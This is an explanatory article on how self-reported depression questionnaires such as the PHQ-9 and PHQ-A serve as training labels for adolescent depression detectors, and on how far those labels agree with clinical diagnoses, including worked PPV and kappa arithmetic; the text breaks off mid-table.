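# Self-Reported Questionnaires as Labels for Detecting Depression in Adolescents

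## What is a questionnaire label for depression, and how does a model use it?

Clinical depression is a mood disorder that lasts for weeks and interferes with a person's life. It often begins in the teenage years. Researchers have built many computer systems that try to detect it from speech, writing, social media posts or phone use data. These systems learn from examples, each of which needs a *label*, the value the system should learn to predict. A *clinical label* comes from a clinician's diagnosis. Because clinicians' time is expensive, many research teams instead ask people to rate their own symptoms on a short form and derive a *questionnaire label* from the answers.

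### The diagnosis

These labels usually stand for major depressive disorder (MDD). The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, restlessness or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A person must have at least five of them in the same two weeks, including at least one of the first two. In children and adolescents, irritable mood can replace depressed mood. Most of the symptoms must be present nearly every day, and they must cause significant distress or impairment. The clinician must also rule out other causes, such as a drug or a physical illness, and check for a past manic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder.

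No blood test or scan can establish whether someone has depression. In research, the usual *reference standard* (the assessment against which researchers judge a test) is a diagnostic interview, in which a trained interviewer asks set questions that follow the diagnostic manual. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, treat the clinician's interview as the gold standard and accept well-tested questionnaires as an alternative. They also warn computer scientists against weaker substitutes, such as counting someone as depressed because they belong to an online depression forum.

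### The PHQ-9, worked through once

The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, has one item for each of the nine DSM-5 symptoms. Respondents mark how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. By convention, 0–4 means minimal symptoms, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20–27 severe. The usual *cut-off* is 10, which means that a person with a total of 10 or more counts as positive.

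The PHQ-9 has several variants. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, which suits studies where nobody is available to respond to a worrying answer. The PHQ-2 keeps only the first two items and has a cut-off of 3. The PHQ-A, for adolescents, adds irritability to the item on low mood and schoolwork to the one on concentration. The American Psychiatric Association distributes an adapted PHQ-A that covers the past seven days instead of two weeks, so two datasets that both used a "PHQ-A" may cover different periods.

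Maya is a fictional 15-year-old who fills in the form at school.

| Problem in the past two weeks | Maya's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure in things | More than half the days | 2 |
| Feeling down, irritable or hopeless | Several days | 1 |
| Trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Tiredness | More than half the days | 2 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | Several days | 1 |
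| Feeling bad about herself | Several days | 1 |
| Trouble concentrating | Several days | 1 |
| Moving slowly, or being restless | Not at all | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Not at all | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** |

Her total is in the moderate band and above the cut-off, so a dataset would record her as positive, usually as a 1 in a column headed "depression". If she had answered two questions slightly differently, marking her sleep "more than half the days" and her feelings about herself "not at all", her total would be 9 and her label 0.

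Maya would also be negative under the PHQ-9's other scoring rule, which is modeled on the DSM-5. That rule requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days (thoughts of death count at any frequency), one of which must be low mood or loss of interest, and she has only three. Conversely, a person can reach 10 with eight symptoms on "several days" and one on "more than half the days", which is quite far from what the manual describes.

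The total also leaves out impairment, which a follow-up question covers without adding any points. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that 87.9% of Americans aged 12 and over who scored 10 or more had at least some difficulty with work, home or social life because of their symptoms. So about one in eight people with a positive score reported no difficulty. Some of them may still have been in distress, which would meet the manual's requirement, but the score doesn't show whether they were.

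### Other labels, and how far they disagree

The Short Mood and Feelings Questionnaire (SMFQ) is also common in studies of young people, particularly in Britain. The young person marks each of 13 statements about the past two weeks as not true (0 points), sometimes true (1) or true (2), for a total of 0 to 26. Researchers have used cut-offs from 8 to 12, so the same answers can be labelled positive in one study and negative in another.

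A label can also come from a single yes-or-no question, as in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey (YRBS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs in American high schools every two years. According to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's published definition, students answer yes if, during the past 12 months, they felt sad or hopeless almost every day for two or more weeks in a row, so that they stopped doing some usual activities. The label therefore involves no score or cut-off.

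The National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) has a module on major depressive episodes that follows the DSM-5 symptom by symptom. Adolescents are classified by a computer rule, based on their answers, as having had an episode in the past year or not. SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025), from the federal agency that runs the survey, reports a yearly average of 17.7% of 12- to 17-year-olds for 2022–2024, with 26.0% of girls and 9.8% of boys. The latest figure is 15.1% for 2025 (SAMHSA, 2026). These are still questionnaire labels, because no clinician examines the adolescents. An episode also doesn't always mean MDD, since people with bipolar disorder have depressive episodes too.

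*Variation in Adolescent Depression Rates*, a policy brief by Jacob, Erickson and Robinson from the University of Michigan's Youth Policy Lab, found national depression rates among young people ranging from 5.7% to 42%. The table lists the surveys behind that range and two newer results.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Ages | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Survey of Children's Health, 2022 | Parent or caregiver | A health care provider has diagnosed depression, now or in the past | 3–17 | 5.7% | Jacob and colleagues |
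| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), 2013–2018 | Adolescent | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 12–17 | 5.8% | Jacob and colleagues |
| NSDUH, 2025 | Adolescent | Major depressive episode in the past year | 12–17 | 15.1% | SAMHSA |
| NSDUH, 2022 | Adolescent | The same | 12–17 | 19% | Jacob and colleagues |
| NHANES, 2021–2023 | Adolescent | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 12–19 | 19.2% | Brody and Hughes |
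| YRBS, 2021 | Student | Sad or hopeless for two weeks in the past year | Grades 9–12 | 42% | Jacob and colleagues |

Neither end of the range is an estimate of how many adolescents have MDD. The 5.7% leaves out everyone who never saw a doctor about depression, and it includes three-year-olds. The 42% comes from the autumn 2021 YRBS, which had more than 17,000 respondents. Many schools were still remote or hybrid at the time (Education Week, 2023). The 42% counts anyone who reported at least two weeks of sadness or hopelessness in the past year, whatever their other symptoms. *Teen Mental Health Showing Signs of Improvement* (Langreo, 2024) gives 40% for 2023 and 30% for a decade earlier.

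The measures also change by different amounts. KFF's *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* reports that the share of adolescents with a past-year depressive episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, a drop of more than a quarter. The share reporting sadness or hopelessness in the YRBS fell by only two percentage points between 2021 and 2023. It fell again by 2025, according to CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), but was still higher than in 2015.

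The two NHANES rows are harder to explain, because both use the same questionnaire and cut-off. The 5.8% is consistent with the data in the CDC report *Mental Health Surveillance Among Children*, which pooled three survey cycles from before the pandemic. The later figure is more than three times as high. Age must explain part of the gap, since only the second sample includes 18- and 19-year-olds, and a real rise probably explains another part. But the survey method also changed in 2021. Interviewers used to ask the depression questions, whereas participants now hear them on a computer and enter the answers themselves. Brody and Hughes also report a rise among everyone aged 12 and over, from 8.2% in 2013–2014 to 13.1% in 2021–2023, but that period includes the same change of method, so the rise could reflect more depression, more candid answers, or both.

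Two labels can give the same overall rate but identify different people. Jacob and colleagues scored the same 9,112 students in an urban Midwestern district on both the PHQ-2 and the PHQ-9. About 34% were positive on each, but 8.6% were positive only on the PHQ-2 and 8.8% only on the PHQ-9, so the choice of form changed the label for roughly one student in six. The students the PHQ-2 missed tended to report tiredness, poor concentration and feelings of worthlessness, none of which it covers.

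### How a model learns from the label

Most depression detectors are *supervised* models, meaning that they learn from examples with known answers. Suppose a team has recordings of 1,000 adolescents talking about their week, and a PHQ-9 score for each. From recording *i* the team computes a set of numbers *xᵢ* (pitch, pauses, word choice), and from the score it sets *yᵢ* = 1 for 10 or more and *yᵢ* = 0 otherwise. The model turns *xᵢ* into a probability *pᵢ* that the label is 1. Training means adjusting the model's internal settings, over and over, to make this quantity small:

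Loss = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Maya's label is 1, so a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.11, while a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. Training therefore adjusts the model's settings to give voices like hers higher probabilities. The loss is calculated from the prediction and the label, not from her actual condition. If she had given the two milder answers, her voice would be the same, but her label would be 0 and training would lower those probabilities instead.

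To test the model, the team sets some participants aside before training, say 200 of the 1,000, and compares the model's predictions for them with their labels. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against faults in the questionnaire, because the 200 labels come from the same form as the other 800. A high test result shows that the model predicts how new people would fill in a PHQ-9.

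Some teams train a model to predict the questionnaire score itself, penalising the squared difference between the predicted and actual totals. Shani and Stade favour this approach, arguing that depression comes in degrees and that a yes-or-no label discards information.

### From a state to a label

Between what a young person is going through and the number in the dataset lie several steps:

state → awareness → answer → score → cut-off → label

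To report a symptom, a person first has to notice it. Someone who has slept badly for months may regard it as normal, and a 13-year-old may not connect boredom or irritability with the words on the form. People also recall the past two weeks imprecisely, and their current mood can affect what they remember. Shani and Stade point to long-term studies in which people's symptoms rose above and fell below the diagnostic threshold from week to week, so a label that was correct when the person filled in the questionnaire may be wrong for a recording made a month later.

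The person then has to report what they know, and they may hide it, exaggerate it, misread an item, tick answers at random, or skip the question. The 2025 NSDUH let respondents distinguish not knowing from not wanting to say. SAMHSA reports that among 12- to 17-year-olds, 11.2% said they had harmed themselves without suicidal intent in the past year, 2.9% were unsure or did not know, and 5.6% did not want to say. Without that last option, adolescents who did not want to say would have to answer yes or no or leave the question blank, and whoever prepares the dataset would have to decide what a blank means. Other adolescents never fill in the form. In the Midwestern district that Jacob and colleagues studied, the response rate was 75% in autumn 2019 and 49% a year later.

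Adding up the answers gives each item the same weight, so three points for poor sleep count as much as three points for feeling worthless. Poor sleep adds points even when a physical illness causes it. Shani and Stade cite evidence that depression questionnaires may partly measure anxiety or general distress. A low total can also hide suicidal thoughts. In the same Midwestern district, 28.7% of the students who said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year scored below 10 on the PHQ-9. These are not all errors, because a student can have thought about suicide during the year without being depressed in the past two weeks, but the total still leaves out something a clinician would ask about at once.

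A PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 puts scores of 9 and 10 in different classes, but scores of 10 and 27 in the same class. Jacob and colleagues mention evidence that a cut-off of 11 may give fewer false positives among adolescents than 10. "PHQ-9 of 10 or more" is an accurate name for the resulting label column, whereas "depressed" or "MDD" makes a claim about the adolescent's condition based only on whether the score reached the cut-off.

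### Terms for judging a label

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disorder whom a test marks positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test marks negative. The *missed-case rate* is 100% minus sensitivity, and the *false-alarm rate* is 100% minus specificity. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people marked positive who have the disorder. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, PPV depends heavily on how common the disorder is in the group.

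*Comparison and application of depression screening tools for adolescents* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 122 adolescent patients, a score above 13 on the Beck Depression Inventory, another self-rating form, had a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 82% and a PPV of 83%. These figures imply that about half of the patients had MDD. If the form had the same sensitivity and specificity among 1,000 school students, 150 of whom had MDD, it would mark 129 of the 150 positive, along with 153 of the other 850. The PPV would be 129 / (129 + 153), or 46%, so more than half of the positive labels would be wrong even though the questionnaire had not changed.

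*Reliability* is the consistency of a measure. Researchers check whether scores on a questionnaire's items rise and fall together, and whether people get similar total scores when they retake it. Li and colleagues describe a study of 6,057 high school students in Changsha, China, in which scores on the revised Beck inventory correlated at 0.76 after a week and at 0.56 after two months. Some of that drop is presumably due to real change in the students.

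*Validity* is whether a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability limits validity because, in classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which is about 0.87 for a reliability of 0.76. But a reliable score is not necessarily valid. An adolescent who has symptoms but denies them all each time will get the same wrong score every time.

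The *AUC*, or area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks people without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues cite a study of 367 Rwandan adolescents in which a children's depression scale had an AUC of 0.825 when compared with a diagnostic interview. Papers on depression models also report AUC, but their positive cases are very often people who scored 10 or more on a questionnaire.

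## How well does a questionnaire score match a clinical diagnosis in adolescents?

Researchers check a questionnaire by giving the same adolescents the questionnaire and a diagnostic interview, close together in time, and counting how often the two agree. Few of these validation studies cover adolescents. In most of those that do, roughly eight or nine in ten adolescents diagnosed with depression in the interview score at or above the chosen cut-off, but so do two or three in ten of those without a diagnosis. Because adolescents without depression are far more numerous, most of the adolescents labeled depressed by their score do not have depression.

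### The validation studies

Laura Richardson led the first test of the PHQ-9 in teenagers. Her team studied 442 patients aged 13 to 17 at Group Health, an American health care organisation, according to the University of Washington's *Screening test validated for depression in adolescents* (2010). HealthDay's *PHQ-9 Effectively Screens Adolescents for Depression* reports that a score of 11 or more had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 77.5% for major depression. Most datasets use a cut-off of 10 instead. Lowering the cut-off can only add positive labels, so at 10 the sensitivity would be at least as high and the specificity no higher.

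*Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of Patient Health Questionnaire* (Luitel, Rimal and colleagues, 2024) compared PHQ-A scores with clinical diagnoses in 413 adolescents aged 12 to 19 in Kathmandu district, Nepal. The researchers first adapted the form with local teenagers, turning its statements into questions and adding a picture scale of water glasses to help respondents choose an answer. Within 72 hours of the questionnaire, four clinical psychologists who did not know the scores interviewed the same adolescents using the K-SADS, a semi-structured interview that lets the clinician probe. They diagnosed depression in 51 adolescents, or 12%. A PHQ-A score of 11 or more had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 71% and a PPV of 31%. About 36% of the sample scored that high, three times the share the psychologists diagnosed.

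The 12% is not the rate of depression in Kathmandu, because the team sought out likely cases by training teachers to refer pupils who seemed depressed or anxious and by recruiting some patients from a children's psychiatric unit. Psychiatric patients tend to have obvious symptoms, which probably made the sensitivity higher than it would be in an ordinary classroom. The specificity may be lower, because only 241 participants had no diagnosis, so about 121 seem to have had an anxiety disorder without depression. Anxious teenagers also sleep badly and struggle to concentrate, so some of the false positives needed help for something other than depression.

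For boys, a cut-off of 11 gave a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 78%, but a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 17%. For girls, the PPV was 40% at the study's recommended cut-off of 13. The lower rate of depression among boys is enough to explain this gap. The figures imply that only about 11 of the 186 boys had depression, against about 40 of the 227 girls. If the boys had been depressed as often as the girls, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of just over 40%. Boys may also answer the form differently, but 11 cases are too few to tell. The sensitivity of 73% is 8 boys out of 11, and one more would have made it 82%.

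Lovero, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of brief screening instruments for internalizing and externalizing disorders*, used a sample closer to that of an ordinary school survey. They picked classes at random in two secondary schools in Maputo, Mozambique, and tested 485 pupils aged 12 to 19. Local psychologists gave each pupil the PHQ-A and the MINI-KID, a structured interview, in random order, with a different interviewer for each. Of these pupils, 41 (8.5%) met the MINI-KID criteria for a current major depressive episode. A PHQ-A cut-off of 8 worked best, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 80%.

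At the conventional cut-off of 10, sensitivity fell to 59% in Maputo, so about 17 of the 41 depressed pupils would have received a negative label. In Kathmandu it was 90%. The two studies used different translations, interviews and recruitment methods, and they can't show which of these differences caused the gap. Anyone building a dataset with a cut-off of 10 in a third country has little basis for guessing which sensitivity to expect.

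Niyibizi, Jansen and colleagues (2026) pooled results from sub-Saharan Africa in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*. Across 27 tests of the PHQ-9 with 8,626 participants, sensitivity was 79% and specificity was 82%. Sensitivity in individual tests ranged from 27% to 95%, and most participants were adult patients or pregnant women.

The review also reports better figures, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 88%, for a subgroup it describes as adolescents and students. Four of the subgroup's eight results come from adolescents in Mozambique, South Africa and Kenya, with specificities from 70% to 80%. Two come from Nigerian university students, both with a specificity of 99%, one from women who had recently given birth, and one from pregnant women. The 88% is therefore too high for adolescents.

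The table shows these four results alongside the one from Nepal. For the African studies, the last two columns are calculated from the review's counts of correct and incorrect classifications.

| Country | Adolescents | Depressed by interview | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive by questionnaire | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 413 | 12% | 11 | 90% | 71% | 36% | 31% |
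| Mozambique | 485 | 8.5% | 8 | 78% | 80% | 25% | 26% |
| South Africa | 302 | 7.6% | 10 | 91% | 76% | 29% | 24% |
| Kenya, one result | 250 | 7.6% | 9 | 95% | 73% | 32% | 23% |
| Kenya, another result | 250 | 7.6% | 9 | 89% | 70% | 34% | 20% |

In every row, at least two-thirds of the adolescents whom the questionnaire labels as depressed are not depressed according to the interview. The sensitivity estimates are rough because they are based on only 134 depressed adolescents across the four countries, 19 of them in Kenya. The specificity estimates are more precise because the studies had many more participants without depression.

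*Bridging the gap* (Philippot, Ibanez and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a trial of exercise counselling in Brussels, gives the PHQ-A a higher pooled sensitivity and specificity of 85% each at a cut-off of 10. But it cites a 2021 BMJ meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues, which covers the PHQ-9 in adults. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* quotes the same figures and confidence intervals from that meta-analysis and correctly attributes them to the PHQ-9. They therefore aren't evidence about the PHQ-A or about adolescents. Among 1,000 people without depression, a specificity of 85% produces 150 false positive labels, while the 71% from Nepal produces 290.

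### What happens when depression is rare

Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 50 (5%) have depression, and that the PHQ-A is as accurate there as it was in Nepal. Then 90% of the 50, or 45, get a positive label, and so do 29% of the other 950, or about 276. The dataset therefore labels 321 pupils, or 32% of the school, as depressed. Only 45 of them have depression, so the PPV is 45 / 321, or 14%.

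In general, if *p* is the true rate of depression, then

share with a positive label = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

and the PPV is the first term divided by the whole sum. Repeating the calculation for other rates gives the following results per 1,000 adolescents.

| True rate | Depressed, positive label | Not depressed, positive label | Share with a positive label | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
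| 5% | 45 | 276 | 32% | 14% |
| 10% | 90 | 261 | 35% | 26% |
| 20% | 180 | 232 | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 450 | 145 | 60% | 76% |

The PPV exceeds 50% only when more than about a quarter of the group has depression, which is plausible in a psychiatric clinic but unlikely in a school. The share of positive labels changes little with the true rate, rising by only three percentage points if depression doubles from 5% to 10%. At a true rate of 5%, the labels match the interview result for only 72% of pupils, whereas labelling every pupil negative would match it for 95%.

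When few adolescents are depressed, the share of positive labels that are correct (the PPV) depends mostly on specificity. At a true rate of 5%, a form with a sensitivity of 90% would need a specificity of about 95% for half its positive labels to be right. *Investigating the prevalence of and factors associated with depressive symptoms*, a study of school pupils in Bangladesh, lists accuracy figures for several forms in adolescents. It lists a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 94% for one adolescent version of the PHQ-9, which would give a PPV of 39% at the same true rate. The Short Mood and Feelings Questionnaire, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 81%, would have a PPV of 18%. The Beck Depression Inventory, with 91% for both, would have a PPV of 35%, but those accuracy figures look too good to rely on. For the second edition of the Beck inventory in adolescents, Philippot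 and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 80% at a cut-off of 16, which would give a PPV of 16%.

The Nepal figures probably don't apply to an ordinary school. A specificity of 71% means that at least 29% of any group would get a positive label, even if nobody in it had depression. But in the American national survey that Brody and Hughes analysed, only 19.2% of those aged 12 to 19 scored 10 or more, and in the surveys before the pandemic the share was 5.8% for 12- to 17-year-olds. The specificity from Richardson's study is also too low to match the survey, since it implies at least 22.5%. Specificity in the national survey must therefore have been higher than in either study. One likely reason is that validation studies recruit more people who are distressed without being depressed, as the study in Nepal did. Adolescents may also admit to fewer symptoms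 in a government survey. The 14% is therefore an illustration, and probably pessimistic for a general survey, though the better-drawn sample in Maputo still had a PPV of only 26%.

### How far cut-offs overstate prevalence

The same arithmetic inflates estimates of how common depression is. Luitel and colleagues warn that even with cut-offs chosen for Nepal, the PHQ-A and the anxiety form they tested alongside it would give prevalence estimates two to four times too high. They estimate that if a PHQ-A survey found depression in 40% of adolescents, the true rate would be closer to 25% among younger adolescents and below 20% among those aged 15 to 19.

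Researchers estimate the prevalence of depression from questionnaire scores so often that Levis, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools*, could compare whole meta-analyses based on questionnaires with ones based on interviews. The clearest numbers come from research on women around childbirth. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* combines 29 studies in which the same women completed that ten-item questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview. By interview, 9.0% had major depression. The two most common questionnaire cut-offs, 10 and 13, gave estimates of 22.2% and 11.5%.

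Raising the cut-off to 14 works on average, since the pooled questionnaire rate then matches the interview rate of 9.0%. In single studies, however, the questionnaire rate at that cut-off ranged from 16.6 percentage points below the interview rate to 18.3 points above it, with a median gap of 3.3 points. These errors are large for a rate of about 9%. A research team with one sample cannot tell where in that range it falls unless it interviews some of its own participants. Methods that adjust a questionnaire rate for known errors have the same weakness, because they need a sensitivity and a specificity, which the team must first obtain.

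The inflation is smaller where depression is common, as the formula predicts. *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version* reports on 1,731 women in a pregnancy study in Pakistan. About a third scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and 26% had depression by interview. Much of the disagreement was just above the cut-off, where 112 women scored between 10 and 14 but did not meet the interview's criteria.

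Some of the largest datasets on adolescents have no clinical diagnoses to compare with the questionnaire answers. In the 2013 Korean Youth Risk Behavior Survey, 31.0% of 72,435 pupils answered yes to a question on sadness and hopelessness worded almost the same as the one in the American survey (Lee and Shin, 2017, *Association of atopic dermatitis with depressive symptoms and suicidal behaviors among adolescents*). The analysis included no diagnostic interviews, so we don't know how many of those roughly 22,000 pupils had depression.

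### Cut-offs chosen and tested on the same adolescents

The accuracy figures above are probably a little too high because of how researchers choose a cut-off. They usually calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible score and pick the score with the highest sum (Youden's index is this sum minus 1). Lovero and colleagues chose 8 in this way and then reported how well it performed in the same 485 pupils. This is a smaller-scale version of testing a model on its own training examples. A cut-off that performs best in one sample does so partly by luck, which won't carry over to a new sample.

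The results from Nepal show how much a few people's answers can change a questionnaire's measured accuracy. Sensitivity was 90% at every cut-off from 8 to 11 and dropped to 80% at 12. Since the sample included 51 depressed adolescents, about five of them must have scored exactly 11. If those five had each rated one symptom a step lower, sensitivity at the recommended cut-off of 11 would have been 80%. The separate cut-off of 13 for 12- to 14-year-olds is based on 15 depressed adolescents, 14 of whom reached it.

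This helps to explain why the recommended cut-offs differ so much, from 8 in Mozambique and 9 in Kenya to 11 in the United States and among older adolescents in Nepal. The PHQ-9 studies in the African review used cut-offs from 4 to 15. Real differences between languages and populations must account for some of the spread, but separating them from chance requires fixing a cut-off in advance and testing it on new adolescents.

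Checklists for judging studies that compare a questionnaire with a clinical diagnosis normally include a question on whether the researchers set the threshold beforehand. Niyibizi and colleagues used one such checklist, QUADAS-2, but replaced that question with one on whether the study had reported or determined a threshold at all, because a newly written questionnaire has no earlier threshold to follow. The change is understandable, but it means that their ratings don't mark a study down for failing to set its threshold beforehand. Even so, they rated 77 of their 128 studies as having a high risk of bias on at least one point.

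Published papers can also leave out cut-offs that performed badly, which makes a questionnaire look more accurate in a meta-analysis of the published figures than it would with the full data. Brooke Levis and colleagues examined this problem for the PHQ-9 in a 2016 conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, comparing ordinary meta-analyses with ones that start from each participant's own score. With every participant's score, a team can calculate the accuracy of every cut-off, whether or not the original paper reported it. Thombs, Benedetti and colleagues (2014) had set out the plan for collecting such data in *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2*.

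### Would the same adolescent get the same label a week later?

Lovero and colleagues retested 49 randomly chosen pupils with the PHQ-A after one week. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.87. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Chinese adaptation of the Patient Health Questionnaire for Adolescents (PHQ-A)*, retested 31 adolescent patients after a week and found a correlation of 0.70. Both samples are small, but the figures are close to the 0.76 for the Beck inventory among students in Changsha. Most teams call this level acceptable, and it is acceptable for comparing group averages.

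A correlation of 0.74 between scores a week apart can still leave many yes-or-no labels unstable. In the Mozambican data, 25% of pupils scored above the cut-off. If scores followed a bell curve, about 37 of every 100 pupils with a positive label would have a negative one a week later. A similar number would move the other way, so 18% to 19% of all pupils would change labels. Real PHQ-A scores cluster near zero, so the exact numbers would differ, and some of the changes would be genuine improvement or decline. Still, a model that predicts one week's labels from speech or text can't be expected to match them much better than the next week's answers do, unless its data also captured whatever made those answers vary.

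For adolescents in psychiatric care, Philippot and colleagues cite 7 points as the smallest change in a person's PHQ-A score that measurement error is unlikely to explain. The PHQ-9's severity bands are mostly five points wide, so a patient can move from "moderate" to "mild" or "moderately severe" on a change too small for a clinician to rely on. Maya, the fictional 15-year-old with a score of 11, would need to drop to 4 before her form alone gave good evidence that she had improved.

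### Ranking and ruling out

The scores are related to depression. In Nepal, the average answers to the nine items add up to 17.0 for adolescents with depression and 5.6 for those without any diagnosis. The AUC was 0.88 for girls and 0.81 for boys in Nepal, and 0.85 in Mozambique. Scores like these can be used to compare classes or schools, or to rank adolescents roughly for follow-up.

PHQ-A scores also tend to rise with severity among adolescents who already have the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues studied 248 adolescents with MDD in Guangdong, whose clinicians rated their present condition on a seven-point scale from normal to extremely ill. Patients rated markedly ill had higher PHQ-A scores than those rated moderately ill, who scored higher than the mildly ill. The scores did not reliably separate patients rated normal from the mildly ill, or the markedly from the severely ill, though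 some of those groups were small. PHQ-A scores also had correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 with two other depression questionnaires, but this is much weaker evidence, since the same patients filled in all three forms and would carry over any habit of exaggerating or playing down their symptoms.

These results support Shani and Stade's preference for training on scores, because the scores rank adolescents better than a cutoff separates those with depression from those without. *Depressive Symptomatology among Norwegian Adolescent Boys and Girls* also recommends continuous scores for research and reserves categories for clinical use.

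Low scores are more reliable than high ones. In the imaginary school with a 5% rate of depression, 679 pupils get a negative label and only 5 of them are depressed. That is 0.7%, compared with 14% of pupils with a positive label. In Maputo, at the cut-off of 8, 9 of the 364 pupils with a negative label had depression, or 2.5%, compared with 8.5% of the whole sample. These low rates are reassuring only if adolescents are more candid with an interviewer than on a form, because a pupil who denied every symptom to both would count in these studies as a correct negative.

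## Is a clinician's diagnosis a more reliable target?

In the accuracy figures for the PHQ-A, every disagreement with a diagnostic interview counts as an error in the questionnaire, which is fair only if the interview is right. But different kinds of interview give different rates of depression, and two clinicians who see the same adolescent often reach different conclusions.

### Two kinds of diagnostic interview

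In a *semi-structured* interview, a clinician asks standard questions, follows up on unclear answers, and decides whether each symptom is present. If a girl says she is always tired, the clinician can ask when it started and whether she has been staying up late. The K-SADS, which the psychologists in Nepal used, is semi-structured. So are the SCID, a common interview for adults, and the KID-SCID, its version for young people.

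In a *fully structured* interview, such as the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI), the interviewer reads a script word for word and adds nothing, so someone without clinical training can do it. The fixed script removes differences between interviewers, but nobody corrects the answer if the adolescent misunderstands a question. The MINI is a short, fully structured interview whose designers accepted more false positives in exchange for speed. Lovero and colleagues used its version for children and adolescents, the MINI-KID, in Mozambique.

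Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of major depression diagnostic classification*, tested whether the choice of interview affects the diagnosis. They pooled the individual records of 17,158 people from 57 studies who had completed a PHQ-9 and one diagnostic interview within two weeks of each other. Among people with similar PHQ-9 scores, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 2.1 times as high with the MINI as with the CIDI, after adjusting for age, gender, country and setting.

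The comparison of fully structured with semi-structured interviews excluded the MINI. Among people who scored 16 or more on the PHQ-9, the odds of a diagnosis were half as high with a fully structured interview as with a semi-structured one. For scores from 7 to 15 there was almost no difference. For scores of 6 or less the odds were about three times as high with a fully structured interview, though the confidence interval (0.98 to 10) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020) combined this dataset with two others of the same type in *Probability of Major Depression Classification Based on the SCID, CIDI, and MINI*. They also found more diagnoses with the MINI than with the SCID, and a weaker link between symptoms and diagnosis with the CIDI.

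The choice of diagnostic interview can change a questionnaire's measured accuracy even if the questionnaire stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people fill in the PHQ-9, with 700 scoring 0–6, 230 scoring 7–15 and 70 scoring 16 or more, and semi-structured interviews would diagnose depression in 7, 46 and 42 of them. A cut-off of 7 would then catch 88 of the 95 cases, a sensitivity of 93%. Under the odds ratios from Levis and colleagues, fully structured interviews would diagnose about 21, 46 and 30 people in the same groups, and the same cut-off would catch 76 of 97 cases, or 78%.

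The type of interview may therefore explain part of the difference in the PHQ-A's sensitivity between Nepal and Mozambique. This is a guess, because the pooled evidence comes from the adult versions of the interviews.

### How often two clinicians agree

Before the American Psychiatric Association published the DSM-5, it tested the manual in clinics. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results from eleven academic centers, four of which treated children and adolescents. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Each then recorded the patient's symptoms on a computer checklist.

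The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when clinicians agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. For MDD, kappa was 0.28 both in adults and in children and adolescents. The adult figure pools four sites that ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. The figure for young people pools Colorado (0.33) and Stanford (0.23) and has a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.41. Clinicians agreed more on some other diagnoses in young people, with kappas of 0.69 for autism and 0.61 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

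At both sites for young people, about 12% of patients had MDD by the DSM-5 criteria. The table shows what a kappa of 0.28 means for 1,000 such patients if each clinician diagnoses MDD in 120 of them.

| | By chance alone | With a kappa of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians diagnose MDD | 14 | 44 |
| Only the first does | 106 | 76 |
| Only the second does | 106 | 76 |
| Neither does | 774 | 804 |
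| Total agreement | 78.9% | 84.8% |

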